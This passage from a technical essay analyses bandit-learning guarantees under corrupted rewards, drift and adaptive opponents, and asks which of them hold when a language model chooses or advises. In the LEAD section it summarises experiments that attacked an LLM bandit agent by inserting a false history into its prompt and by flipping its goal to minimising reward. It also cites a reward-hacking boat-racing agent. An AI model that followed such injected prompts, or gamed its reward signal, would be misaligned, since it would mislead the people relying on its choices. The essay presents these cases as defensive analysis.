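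*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) later tightened the third bound, mostly for cases where C is nearly proportional to the length of the game. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists extensions of these bounds to settings where options are described by features, where the learner compares options in pairs, and where several learners cooperate. It adds an extension to ranked lists.

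All three algorithms in the table assume an attacker who acts before the choice. If the attacker acts afterwards, their low regret lets him steer them with a small budget, for the reason Jun and colleagues identified. The two sets of results are consistent because, without seeing the shop's choices, the roaster would need a budget of 3,000 to make tea look like a 10% seller throughout, and with a budget that large the bounds allow the shop to lose everything. An owner relying on these algorithms therefore has to know who can see the choices before the rewards are recorded.

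### When nothing limits the lies

The reward that reaches the learner can also be wrong without an attacker. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mentions a program trained on a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The paper models such cases with a true reward for each situation and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the learner observes.

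If every true reward and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is provably at least half that of the worst possible learner.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose coffee sells to 30% of customers and tea to 40%, and the records are honest. In the mirror world, coffee sells to 70% and tea to 60%, but the records swap sales and refusals. The owner sees the same figures in both worlds, 30% for coffee and 40% for tea, so any policy behaves the same way in both. Showing only tea is right in the first world and loses 1,000 sales in the second. Showing only coffee does the reverse. Splitting the rounds equally loses 500 in each, and no policy can keep both losses below 500.

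Here the rewards and the lies are fixed from the start. Nik Khah's game applies the same reasoning to a change partway through, when either the payouts swap or the reporter starts lying.

A shop owner might see tea's recorded acceptance rate fall from 40% to 20% at round 5,001, while coffee's is 30%. If the fall is real, the owner should disregard the older records and switch to coffee. If it is fake, the owner should disregard the newer records and keep offering tea. The sales records fit both explanations equally well, and either mistake loses 500 sales, so the owner should switch if a real fall seems more likely than a fake one.

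Assuming a corruption budget is one way to distinguish manipulation from genuine drift. An attacker with C = 100 who fakes a fall of 0.2 runs out of budget after about 500 showings of tea, so if the low figures continue beyond that, the fall must be real. An owner who waits this long loses about 50 sales if tea really has got worse, and tolerating more manipulation would mean waiting longer. A drift detector would usually have restarted much earlier, which is the right response to a bad harvest but a mistake if a dishonest roaster faked the fall.

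Limiting how many situations have false rewards does not by itself protect a learner. Everitt and colleagues also considered learners that know that only a few situations are corrupt and try to infer the true rewards from the observed ones. Even when two situations out of ten are corrupt, such a learner can end up losing 0.9 per round, close to the maximum. It settles on the situation that looks best, and because it can learn about that situation's reward only by being there, it never gets evidence that the observed reward is false.

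One remedy is to let the learner observe the same reward from several sources. If at most q sources are corrupt, more than 2q sources are enough, because the honest ones always form a majority. The learner can then find the true rewards in finite time, and its average regret per round approaches zero. A shop owner who suspects one of the shop's records could compare the till, the stockroom count and the bank statement. This would expose false entries in the till, but not customers whom the roaster pays to decline the tea, because they really do decline and all three records would agree. To catch them, the owner would need evidence about who the customers are.

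### When an early choice changes everything after it

In all these results, the true reward of an option doesn't depend on what the learner did before. If it does, a learner can have almost no regret by the usual measure and still do terribly.

Suppose the shop's first customer is a food critic, and the shop offers coffee. The critic writes a scathing review, and no customer ever accepts anything again. If the shop had offered tea, the critic would have accepted it and written a glowing review, and every later customer would have accepted whatever the shop offered.

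| | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to 10,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop earns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tea in every round, after the scathing review | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tea in every round, after the glowing review | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |

Ordinary regret is the difference between the first two rows, with the scathing review held fixed, which is 1. The third row shows what the shop would have earned if it had shown tea from the start. Policy regret is the difference between that row and the first, which is 10,000.

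Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced policy regret for bandits in their 2012 paper *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They proved that no learner can guarantee low policy regret if the environment's memory is unlimited. For example, with two options, any learner picks one of them in round 1 with a probability of at least one half. If picking that option eliminates all later rewards, the learner loses about half of all possible rewards on average, and later learning can't recover them.

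Stronger guarantees are possible if the environment reacts only to the learner's last m choices. Arora and colleagues showed that the learner can then divide the rounds into blocks and play one option throughout each. Choices from the previous block affect only the first m rounds of a new one. After that, the rewards are the same as if the learner had always played the current option, which is the comparison that policy regret requires.

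The block length, τ, affects two sources of regret. An algorithm such as Exp3 that makes T/τ decisions, each lasting τ rounds, has a regret of about √(τT). The first m rounds of each block can add up to mT/τ more across all blocks. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. For T = 10,000 rounds and a memory of m = 5 choices, the best block length is about 100 rounds, which gives a total regret of about 1,500, ignoring constants.

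That is 15% of the largest possible reward, which is too much to be useful to the shop. Over a million rounds the share falls to about 3%, because the total grows as T^(2/3), more slowly than the number of rounds T. In 2014 Dekel, Ding and two co-authors proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in general, even when the environment reacts only to the previous choice.

Policy regret compares the learner with someone who plays a single option throughout, so a learner with no policy regret could still miss the gain from alternating between the offers when the regulars' cupboards are full of tea. For policy regret to count that gain, the shop would have to include "alternate" among its options.

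*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) limits the strength of the environment's reaction instead of its memory. The environment may remember the whole history, but that history can shift an option's expected loss only slightly in any round, and the shifts over T rounds can total at most a constant times √T. Ordinary and policy regret then differ by no more than that total, so an algorithm that keeps ordinary regret low also keeps policy regret low. With a constant of 1, customers' reactions in the shop could shift the acceptance rate by an average of one percentage point per round. The critic far exceeds this limit. The paper's algorithm also needs full feedback, so it would suit an investor better than the grocer.

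### Forecasts that change what they predict

A shop can also affect its customers through its predictions. Suppose it displays a forecast of the share of customers who will accept the tea, and a higher forecast makes the tea more attractive. If the forecast is q, the true share is 0.3 + 0.25q. The owner starts with a forecast of 60%, observes that 45% accept, and updates the forecast to match. Repeating this gives 41.25%, then about 40.3%, and the figures settle at 40%.

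Perdomo, Zrnic and two co-authors named this situation performative prediction in a 2020 paper of that title. They call a forecast such as 40% *performatively stable* because it is the best forecast for the data it brings about. Retraining on those data therefore leaves it unchanged. The *performative optimum* is the forecast with the lowest error once its own effect on the data is included.

The stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ. Suppose the shop measures its error for each customer as the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a sale, 0 for a refusal). The average error is 0.2400 at the stable forecast of 40%. It reaches its minimum, 0.2388, at a forecast of 35%, although 38.75% of customers then accept. This deliberate mismatch adds some error, but the lower forecast also moves the true share further from 50%, where individual decisions are hardest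 to predict, and that reduces the error by more. The optimum depends on how the shop measures error, and an owner who cared only about selling tea would instead display the highest forecast possible.

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining settles down. Their condition involves three quantities:

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit.
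- γ measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from their best values.
- β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes when the data or the settings change.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor with each retraining. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the tea example, ε is 0.25, and each retraining removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

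If the reaction is stronger, retraining may never settle. Suppose the shop forecasts attendance at a weekly tasting, and customers stay away when they expect a crowd. If attendance is 110 minus 1.2 times the forecast, a forecast of 50 would be stable. But if the shop first forecasts 60 and then uses each week's attendance as the next forecast, attendance goes from 38 to about 64 to about 33, and the error grows each week.

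Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between the stable point and the optimum is at most proportional to ε/γ, so the two are close when the reaction is weak. But convergence alone doesn't bring the shop to the optimum. At 40% the tea forecast matches the results exactly, so the owner sees no reason to change it. To discover that 35% has a lower error, the owner would have to try other forecasts and measure how customers respond.

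## Which guarantees survive when a language model advises or decides

Each bound in the last two sections holds only for a particular algorithm under stated premises. Exp3's upper bound of about 310 lost sales, for example, depends on drawing each offer with exactly the probability that Exp3 computed. A language model that picks offers from the history in its prompt doesn't draw them this way, so the bound doesn't apply.

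At temperature zero, a model should always give the same reply to the same prompt. That makes it a deterministic rule, and Hartline's adversary can hold any such rule to zero sales. A higher temperature helps only if it makes the choice random enough. A model that picks its favourite offer 99% of the time would make only about 100 sales in 10,000 rounds if the adversary always put the reward on the other offer. Ordinary customers are much less hostile than this adversary, so a model may still do well in practice, but no theorem guarantees it.

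An algorithm's proof also doesn't carry over when a language model performs the steps. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) tests this with posterior sampling, an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over how the environment might work, draws one possibility at random, acts as if it were true, and then updates the distribution. In the paper's version, a language model does each of these steps, and a written summary of what is known and unknown replaces the distribution. In a task with random outcomes, regret grew linearly when the model was GPT-4o, but with o1-mini it was about as low as the classic algorithm's. The existing theory allows for actions that are only roughly optimal for the drawn possibility, but not for arbitrary errors in drawing and updating.

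Researchers have tried to recover guarantees by using an algorithm to check the model's suggestions, by letting the model advise an algorithm that makes the final choice, and by training the model to behave like an algorithm with a proven bound.

### Wrapping the model in an algorithm that checks it

*Beyond Numeric Rewards* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies dueling bandits, in which the learner shows two options and sees only which one wins. Suppose the grocer now has five offers and asks each customer to choose between two of them. Tea beats each of the others 60% of the time. An option's gap is the amount by which tea's chance of beating it exceeds one half, so the gap is 0.1 for each of the other four offers and zero for tea itself. Strong regret adds the gaps of both options shown. Weak regret counts only the smaller gap, so it is zero whenever tea is one of the pair.

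On its own, GPT-4 Turbo had lower weak regret than the standard algorithms when the options had a consistent ranking. It quickly found the best option and kept including it in comparisons, but it went on comparing the same few leaders instead of committing to one. A learner ends the comparisons by pairing the best option with itself, and the model wrongly treated this as against the rules, even when the prompt allowed it. Xia and colleagues also tried a crude fix, committing to the first option the model paired with itself, but that option was sometimes not the best.

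Their better repair, LEAD, works as follows:

1. The model suggests two of the remaining options. LEAD duels them repeatedly until one is clearly ahead or the match reaches a fixed limit.
2. The winner then duels every other remaining option. If it beats them all, LEAD repeats the duels under a stricter standard and adopts the option if it wins again.
3. If it loses a match, LEAD sets the suggestion aside and runs one round of Interleaved Filter 2 (IF2), a standard algorithm from 2012. IF2 has its own current favourite, compares it equally often with each remaining option, and drops those that have clearly lost.
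4. LEAD asks the model for another pair from the options that are left, and continues until only one remains.

Whatever the model suggests, LEAD's expected strong regret is at most of order K log T / ε, up to smaller logarithmic factors, where ε is the gap between the best option and the second best. IF2 alone has a bound of the same order, so even malicious suggestions can't raise the order of the bound. For the five offers over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 460, ignoring constants. If the model's suggestions always include the best option from some round T₀ onwards, the bound on weak regret falls to about T₀ + K log(K log T) / ε, or T₀ + 190, which is less than half of 460 when T₀ is small.

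Checking the adviser's suggestions adds regret, and a converse theorem shows that no algorithm can avoid this. To keep weak regret below T₀ for every possible adviser, an algorithm would have to include each suggested option in all its duels once the model named it. If the adviser were working for the coffee roaster and never named tea, that algorithm would incur regret in every round.

Another theorem in the paper covers a model with no wrapper. When a pair includes the best option, an attacker, with a fixed probability, alters the prompt so that this option drops out. The attacker can do this in at most Φ rounds, and the model's regret is then at least of order min(Φ, T/K). Most of this loss comes from the proof's assumption that, in the worst case, the model picks pairs at random. Random pairs of the five offers leave out tea in 6,000 of 10,000 rounds, which produces a weak regret of 600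 with no attacker. An attacker who can act in every round and succeeds half the time adds only 200.

The experiments are better evidence of vulnerability. In one, Xia and colleagues added a false history to the prompt in which every inferior option had beaten the best one ten times. GPT-4 Turbo got stuck comparing inferior options, while LEAD escaped because IF2 compares all remaining options equally. In the other, they changed the prompt's goal from maximising reward to minimising it. The model consistently recommended bad options, but LEAD's regret stayed close to the best achievable. Under both attacks, LEAD settled on the best option within 2,000 rounds, while the regret of the model used alone kept growing.

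Both attacks changed only the prompt. LEAD's own tally came from real duels, so LEAD still had uncorrupted data to use. If the roaster paid customers to choose coffee, the false results would also reach IF2, and LEAD has no corruption budget to account for them.

Applying the theorem also requires a value for ε, and a shop would not know it. Even if the shop knew that ε was 0.1, the limit for a single match between two of the five offers would be about 6,100 duels, although several hundred would usually settle it. The settings that performed best with the ordinary prompt stopped each match after 50 duels, far fewer than the proof requires.

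Finally, LEAD's guarantee assumes that preferences never change. LEAD drops options permanently, so if tea wins early and its blend later gets worse, the shop keeps selling tea. The guarantee therefore covers bad advice but not drift. A natural repair would be to restart LEAD whenever a detector reports a change, as DAL does with its base algorithm, but Xia and colleagues don't analyse this.

### Treating the model as one expert among several

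An older algorithm, EXP4, does connect advice with drift. It comes from the same 2002 paper by Auer and three co-authors as EXP3.S, and it gives weights to advisers, called experts, instead of to options. In each round, every expert recommends an option or gives a probability for each option. EXP4 mixes the recommendations according to the weights and draws an offer. If the offer sells, it raises the weights of the experts who favoured it. With N experts, its expected reward falls short of the best expert's by at most 2.63 × √(KT ln N).

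Suppose the shop consults a language model, the rule "always coffee", the rule "always tea", and the random-choice expert that the theorem requires. The bound is then about 438 sales, compared with 310 for Exp3 alone. Consulting the model therefore raises the bound by 128 sales, however bad its advice is.

In return, the shop gains some protection under drift. In the earlier example, tea overtakes coffee halfway and either offer alone makes 6,000 sales. A model that read the wholesaler's email and switched at the right moment would make about 7,000, so EXP4 would make at least about 6,560. EXP3.S, which has no adviser, is guaranteed only to make at least about 5,700. EXP4 needs no limit on the number or size of changes, because the model has to follow them. If the model misses the change, the shop has only the ordinary guarantee against the best single offer.

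That comparison uses the advice the model actually gave, which was based on the history EXP4 produced. If EXP4 rarely showed tea, the prompt contains few results for tea, and the model may give worse advice than it would have given with full control of the shop. The bound does not count this difference, much as ordinary regret does not count the food critic's later reviews. Like any no-regret algorithm, EXP4 is also vulnerable to attacks that alter the rewards.

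An adviser could instead predict the loss from every option before each round. Wei, Luo and Agarwal (2020) show in *Taking a Hint* that if the predictions have total error E, regret over T rounds of a plain bandit problem can fall from order √T to order √E. The gain is much smaller when the best option depends on features of each customer. The best possible rate is then the lower of √T and √E × T^(1/4), and the learner can achieve it only if it knows E in advance.

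For 10,000 rounds, these two rates are equal when E is 100, so the predictions improve the guarantee only if their errors average less than 0.01 per round. A learner that isn't given E can still achieve √E × T^(1/3), but this improves on √T only if E is below about 22. To meet either limit, the adviser would have to predict individual decisions almost perfectly. Even knowing that exactly 40% of customers buy tea would leave its errors far above both limits, because each customer either buys or doesn't.

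### Counting predictions as customers

Many systems use predictions more directly, by entering them in the records as if they were sales data. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) does this for news headlines. If a model predicts that 1% of readers will click, *LOLA* can record this as one click from 100 imaginary readers or ten clicks from 1,000. It then calculates two UCB scores for each headline, one from real readers only and one that includes the imaginary readers, and uses the lower score.

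How long a mistake lasts depends on how many imaginary customers each prediction counts as. Suppose coffee sells to 30% of customers and tea to 40%, but the model predicts 30% for coffee and 20% for tea. Suppose also that UCB adds its textbook allowance for uncertainty, √(2 ln t / n), where t is the round and n counts real and imaginary customers, and that coffee sells exactly at its average rate. If each prediction counts as 100 customers, the shop first shows tea at about round 120. If it counts as 1,000, the shop never shows tea in 10,000 rounds and loses 1,000 sales.

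The rule that Ye and colleagues adapted comes from Gur and Momeni (2022), who assumed that the learner knows both the size of the extra sample and its error. With a language model's predictions, the learner knows neither. Ye and colleagues chose the sample size by testing different values on earlier headlines, which works as long as the model's errors on new headlines resemble its errors on old ones. That assumption is reasonable, but it is not enough to support a bound.

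In simulations with data from 17,681 headline tests at the publisher Upworthy, LOLA collected 6–7% more clicks than UCB when there were few readers and 2–3% more when there were many. The tests averaged just over four headlines each, and the best model picked the winner in only 47% of tests, so predictions can be useful even when they are only modestly accurate. These tests included no attacker and no change in readers' tastes within a test.

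A system can also adjust the weight of predictions as it runs. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict each reward before it arrived and, once it had arrived, to predict what the other options would have earned. They added the predictions for the unplayed options to LinUCB's data with a weight below 1. In the gated version, this weight shrinks as the model's recent squared error on the played options grows.

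With a constant weight, repeated wrong predictions can outweigh the real evidence. Suppose the shop has shown tea ten times and sold it four times, and then shows only coffee. If the model predicts 20% for tea in every round and each prediction counts as a tenth of a customer, then after 1,000 further rounds the predictions weigh as much as 100 customers. The estimate for tea is then about 22%, although tea sold 40% of the times it was shown.

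Pershin and colleagues argue that fading the predictions' weight to zero is a safeguard, because LinUCB then eventually returns to its usual bound. Whether it does depends on how quickly the weight fades. If the weight starts at 0.1 and falls exponentially over about 100 rounds, all the predictions for one option together never count for more than ten real customers. Under another schedule in the paper, where the weight falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, they count for about 46 customers after 10,000 rounds and 92 after a million. This total grows logarithmically, as does the number of times UCB algorithms try inferior-looking options, so the predictions can continue to count for as much as the real data on those options indefinitely. The safeguard therefore needs a cap on the total weight. The paper contains no formal regret analysis.

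On a news recommendation task, cumulative regret after 100 rounds was 32 without the model, 26 with a constant weight, and 33 with gating. Pershin and colleagues conclude that gating suppressed useful advice from the model. But with the errors they report, between 0.05 and 0.08, their formula gives weights of 0.13 to 0.18, more than the constant weight of 0.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain the difference. Regret rose more, from 26 to 35, when the prompt asked what reward each article would have produced instead of whether this user would click on it.

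The gate has a more basic flaw for a shop under attack, because it measures errors only on the options the shop shows. A model that predicts coffee sales well but was given a false report about tea would keep its high weight as long as the shop showed only coffee.

### How wrong a starting guess can be

Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, measured how wrong starting estimates affect a program that chooses which of three language models should answer each question. The program can start with estimates from past data. Taberner-Miller varied the quality of these estimates and gave them weight equivalent to 10 to 1,000 observations, running each setting 20 times on 1,824 questions. Without starting estimates, median regret was 78.2.

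| Source of the starting guess | Strength 10 | Strength 100 | Strength 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative past questions | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Mathematics questions only | 66.7 | between the two | 60.9 |
| Best and worst models swapped | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

Only the swapped estimates did harm. Estimates from mathematics questions helped even though all three models do about equally well on them. At full strength, a good estimate reduced median regret by 23 and a swapped one raised it by 29. At strength 10, the good estimate still reduced it by 13, more than half the full benefit, and the swapped one did not raise it. An owner who doubts the source of an estimate can therefore keep much of its benefit by using it at low strength.

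Some of the gain may have come from a different exploration setting in the runs without a guess. The estimates also came from past data, not a language model, and conditions stayed the same throughout. Honest mistakes may rarely swap the best and worst options, but a manipulator would try to swap them. The program limits the damage by discounting old evidence, so a starting guess loses about 95% of its weight over 1,000 rounds. This safeguard is practical, but no theorem supports it. Taberner-Miller notes that several design changes, made mainly to control spending, void the formal bounds of the algorithms the program builds on.

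### What an alarm is worth

A model can also advise by raising an alarm when conditions seem to have changed. The shop can respond to the alarm with 50 test showings of tea and switch only if tea sells better.

In the example where tea overtakes coffee halfway, each test of tea before the change loses 0.2 sales on average, so a false alarm loses 10 sales. A prompt true alarm saves about 100 sales compared with checking tea in 10% of rounds, because the shop no longer waits 500 rounds to collect 50 results. But the owner may come to trust the alarm and stop checking, and a missed alarm can then lose all 1,000 sales available from switching.

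| Share of rounds spent checking tea | Lost if the alarm is prompt | Lost if the alarm never comes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 200 |
| 5% | 50 | 250 |
| None | 0 | 1,000 |

Each false alarm adds 10 lost sales to these figures. Checking in 5% of rounds is better on average than checking in 10% if the model catches more than half of all changes. Not checking at all is better than checking in 5% only if the model misses fewer than one change in 16. If the model misses a share q of changes, the best rate of checking is about 10% × √q, which is 5% for a model that misses a quarter of them. If the shop checks at that rate and the model misses every change, it loses 250 sales, only 50 more than if it had checked in 10% of rounds.

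Fake emails can set off false alarms, but a cap of ten tests would limit the damage to 100 sales. An attacker who can also fake the 50 test results defeats this design, because the shop would then switch based on false evidence.

A language model could also serve as DAL's detector if someone established how often it raises false alarms and how quickly it detects real changes. Measurements from a quiet period would not be enough, because they may not hold once people write emails to mislead the model.

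### Advice against an opponent who also learns

In the examples so far, customers don't adjust to the shop's strategy. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies advice in a repeated game against an opponent who uses a no-regret algorithm. In a story adapted from one of the paper's examples, the grocer decides each round whether to run a promotion, and a rival shop decides whether to start a price war.

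| | Rival stays calm | Rival starts a price war |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | grocer 0, rival 3 | grocer 0, rival 1 |
| Promotion | grocer 1, rival −5 | grocer −10, rival −1 |

The rival does better by staying calm as long as the grocer promotes in fewer than a third of rounds. The grocer's best plan is to stay just below that limit, which earns it about 1/3 per round. This is the Stackelberg strategy, the best mix of actions to commit to when the other side will respond in its own interest. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, the grocer earns nothing.

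The grocer doesn't know the rival's payoffs, so a model that predicts them could be valuable. If the model predicts a limit of 30% instead of 33%, the grocer earns 0.3 per round by following the prediction. The ideal algorithm would earn close to the Stackelberg amount when the prediction is nearly right and have no regret when it is wrong.

These two aims conflict. If the grocer promotes in a third of 10,000 rounds and the rival doesn't start a price war, the grocer earns 3,333. With the rival's behaviour held fixed, promoting every time would have earned 10,000, so ordinary regret is 6,667. But promoting every time would have made the rival start a price war, and only policy regret accounts for that reaction. Good play against this rival therefore scores badly on ordinary regret, the usual measure, so an algorithm must be able to determine when to ignore that measure.

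With only two actions on each side, the grocer can test the model's suggestion by promoting slightly less often than it suggests, then slightly more often, and checking whether the rival's response changes in between. Handina and colleagues proved that this doesn't extend to all larger games. In one such game, no algorithm achieves both aims against every no-regret opponent, because an opponent that needs low regret only by the end of the game can steer the algorithm away from the good outcome.

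Considering only opponents with low regret in every window of φ rounds is of limited help, because in some games checking a prediction still takes on the order of φ rounds for each combination of actions. With ten prices on each side and a window of 100 rounds, checking takes about 10,000 rounds, which is the length of the whole game. Finding the best strategy without any advice would take about as long.

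A weaker guarantee still holds against these opponents. An algorithm that tries the advice, checks the results and falls back if necessary earns at least as much as in some equilibrium that two no-regret learners could reach. It earns more against some opponents if the advice is good enough. The grocer needs upper limits on the length of the window and on the rival's regret within it. These theorems apply to advice from any source, so a better language model would not remove the impossibility.

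### Training a model to behave like a proven algorithm

The remaining approach is to change the model itself. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training objective called regret-loss. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its regret over many sequences of losses, rather than teaching it from examples of good actions.

In general, such training supports only a statistical guarantee. If regret is low on the training sequences, it should also be low on new sequences of the same kind. A no-regret guarantee is much stronger because it must hold for every possible sequence, including those an attacker designs.

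Park and colleagues closed this gap for one very small network, with a single layer of self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates parts of its input to each other. They proved that minimising regret-loss can lead this network to implement a known algorithm, follow-the-regularised-leader. In each round, the algorithm chooses the mix of options with the best record so far, after subtracting a penalty for extreme mixes, so a few good results can't make it commit completely to one option. When the network implements this algorithm, the algorithm's worst-case bound applies to the network too.

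The proof doesn't extend to a commercial model with many layers. It also assumes full feedback, which the grocer doesn't get. Park and colleagues use a different argument to link ordinary pretrained models to follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to each option's record before picking the best. The link depends on assumptions about the people whose decisions appear in the training data, and nobody outside the developer can easily check those assumptions. In experiments, they also found simple cases in which GPT-4's regret grew linearly.

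Another group of theorems concerns transformers that learn to imitate bandit algorithms. Lee and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the best action from a record of earlier play, and showed that under ideal conditions this amounts to posterior sampling. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) proved that a large enough transformer, trained on records of play, can approximate LinUCB and Thompson sampling. A transformer that imitates an algorithm well also has that algorithm's weaknesses. Under drift, for example, LinUCB's dynamic regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a transformer that copies it faithfully has no useful guarantee.

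Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, extended this work to drift. They bound a trained transformer's dynamic regret by the sum of three terms, here without constants and logarithms:

- T² × √R × (√(1/N) + √ε), for the error from learning to imitate, where N is the number of training games, ε is how closely a transformer can match the teacher, and R, which is at least 1, measures how differently the two play;
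- ε × K × T, for the remaining mismatch with the teacher;
- the lower of √(ST) and V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T, the regret of a good algorithm for drifting rewards.

The paper takes its title from the last term, which is between 100 and 200 for the shop. The first term is far larger. With T = 10,000 and R at its minimum, it stays above the number of rounds unless training uses more than 100 million games and ε is below one in 100 million. The theorem allows the network's width to grow as T log T / ε, which is about 13 trillion units in a layer at that precision. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for any existing network in a game of this length. In experiments, the transformers did far better than the bound and matched or beat the expert algorithms.

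The last term also has the same form as MASTER's rate, and the theorem uses Wei and Luo's conditions on the base algorithm. If its proof also depends on the lemma in which Gerogiannis and colleagues found an error, it needs the same correction.

These results describe networks trained on bandit games and then used on similar ones. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) tests how well such training carries over to other games when the network is a language model. Models trained on UCB's choices had regret similar to UCB's in the kind of game they were trained on, and on average they also did well in others. However, one model trained on five options with yes-or-no rewards had some very poor runs when the rewards varied continuously. Another, which learned by trial and error with a score based on UCB, remained robust. The poor runs matter to a shop that wants a guarantee, because an attacker will try to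 produce them.

The proofs also assume that the whole history fits in the prompt, which for the shop means 10,000 rounds. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) lists a theory of limited context under drift among the field's open problems. A short prompt isn't necessarily a handicap, since sliding-window UCB by design uses only about 600 recent rounds and still has a bound. But that bound depends on how the algorithm uses those rounds as well as on which ones it keeps.

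### Guarantees and their premises

The table covers the main guarantees, all of which assume that the recorded rewards have not been manipulated. If they might have been, the shop also needs a corruption budget or an independent check.

| Guarantee | Premise | Does a language model meet it? | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3's bound on regret | Choices follow the computed probabilities | No, if it picks the offers | Let the algorithm draw, with the model as an expert |
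| EXP4's bound against the best expert | The adviser makes a recommendation in every round | Yes, however bad the advice | Nothing further for the bound; following drift still depends on a good adviser |
| LEAD's bound under any advice (Xia and colleagues) | Preferences never change and the smallest gap is known | Nothing is required of the model | Restarts after detected changes, still without a proof for LEAD |
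| UCB's or LinUCB's bound with added predictions | The error of the predictions is known or their total weight is limited | Not by itself | A small cap on the total weight |
| DAL's bound with the model as detector | Few false alarms and quick detection | Unknown | Continued forced exploration and a numerical detector alongside |
| Stackelberg earnings with good advice, no regret with bad (Handina and colleagues) | The learner can check the advice cheaply | Not in general, for any adviser | A weaker target, against opponents with low regret in every window |
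| Dynamic regret of a trained transformer (Chen, Ito and Imaizumi) | Vast training on similar games and the full history in the prompt | No, for a general-purpose model | Running the proven algorithm itself |

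## Experiments in which the rewards or rules change

No theorem covers a general-purpose language model that picks the offers itself, so researchers test how it handles drift by changing the rewards at a known moment and observing what it chooses next. The first experiments used number games of a few hundred rounds. Newer ones also use agents, language models that work through a task in many steps by calling software tools.

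### Early tests

In 2023, De Curtò and colleagues had GPT-3.5 guide a bandit algorithm by answering "explore" or "exploit" while the rewards changed. They compared this method only with ε-greedy and UCB. A comparison with discounted or sliding-window UCB would have shown much more about drift.

Park and colleagues ran a more careful test in 2024, mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round of their main experiments, the model received the losses of both options in all earlier rounds and gave a probability for each option. With this full feedback, the model never had to explore. The losses ranged from 0 to 10. In some games they were random, and in others they followed a straight line or a wave.

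A few hundred rounds can't prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because that is a claim about games of any length. Park and colleagues therefore used two statistical tests:

- The first test counts how often the average regret per round falls from one round to the next. If falls and rises were equally likely, the count would behave like heads in a series of coin tosses. In a game of 25 rounds, for example, 18 or more falls out of 24 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.
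- The second test fits a curve in which regret grows as t^β, where t is the number of rounds. A β below 1 means that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The models passed in most cases, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than two standard no-regret algorithms. In longer games of 500 rounds, however, GPT-4o's β was between 0.83 and 0.86 on three of the four kinds of sequence, higher than the standard algorithms' 0.52 to 0.79. At those rates, doubling the length of the game multiplies GPT-4o's regret by about 1.8 and the algorithms' regret by 1.4 to 1.7.

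Neither test establishes that a model followed the changes. A model passes the first test even if its average regret falls slowly towards a level above zero, in which case its total regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Both tests also use ordinary regret, which leaves out the gain from switching when the best option changes.

On two other sequences, the tests could not rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to the number of rounds. In one, the better option alternated every round, with some noise in the losses. GPT-4 had easily predicted an exact alternation but failed on the noisy version. In the other, Park and colleagues waited for the model's probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the option with the higher probability and 0 to the other. The better fixed option loses at most 5 per round on average, while a model that puts 70% on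 one option loses 7. Only a model that stays close to 50:50 keeps its regret low. Transformers that Park and colleagues trained directly on regret did well on both sequences.

They also found that GPT-4's performance depended on how the history was presented. In one sequence, the better option alternated for a while and then stayed the same until the end. GPT-4 beat both standard algorithms when given the full list of past losses, but did much worse than either when given only each option's total loss. In games with fixed rewards, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) had found that such summaries were the key to success.

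### How old results mislead

Totals leave out when each result occurred. Suppose the shop has shown tea 200 times and sold it 80 times. Tea may have sold to 40% of customers throughout, or it may have sold 70 times in the first 100 showings and 10 times in the last 100. In the second case, the first 100 results are stale, and a summary mixes them with the current ones. The full list keeps the order, but the model has to work out which results to disregard, and the list gets longer every round.

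A player's total reward is a poor guide to this problem, because a few bad stretches after changes barely affect the total of a long game. Researchers therefore measure recovery directly:

- *Lose-shift* is how often a player switches to the other option after a loss.
- *Perseveration* is the number of rounds in a row in which a player stays with the old best option after a change.
- *Post-change regret* adds up the expected reward lost in a fixed number of rounds after a change.
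- A comparison with a matched game without a change separates the effect of the change from the general difficulty of the task.

For example, suppose coffee sold to 80% of customers and tea to 20%, and the two rates have just swapped. The shop then shows coffee, coffee, coffee, tea, coffee, tea, tea, tea. Its perseveration is 3. Each of the four times it showed coffee, it lost an expected 0.6 sales, so its post-change regret over these eight rounds is 2.4 sales.

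### Two options that trade places

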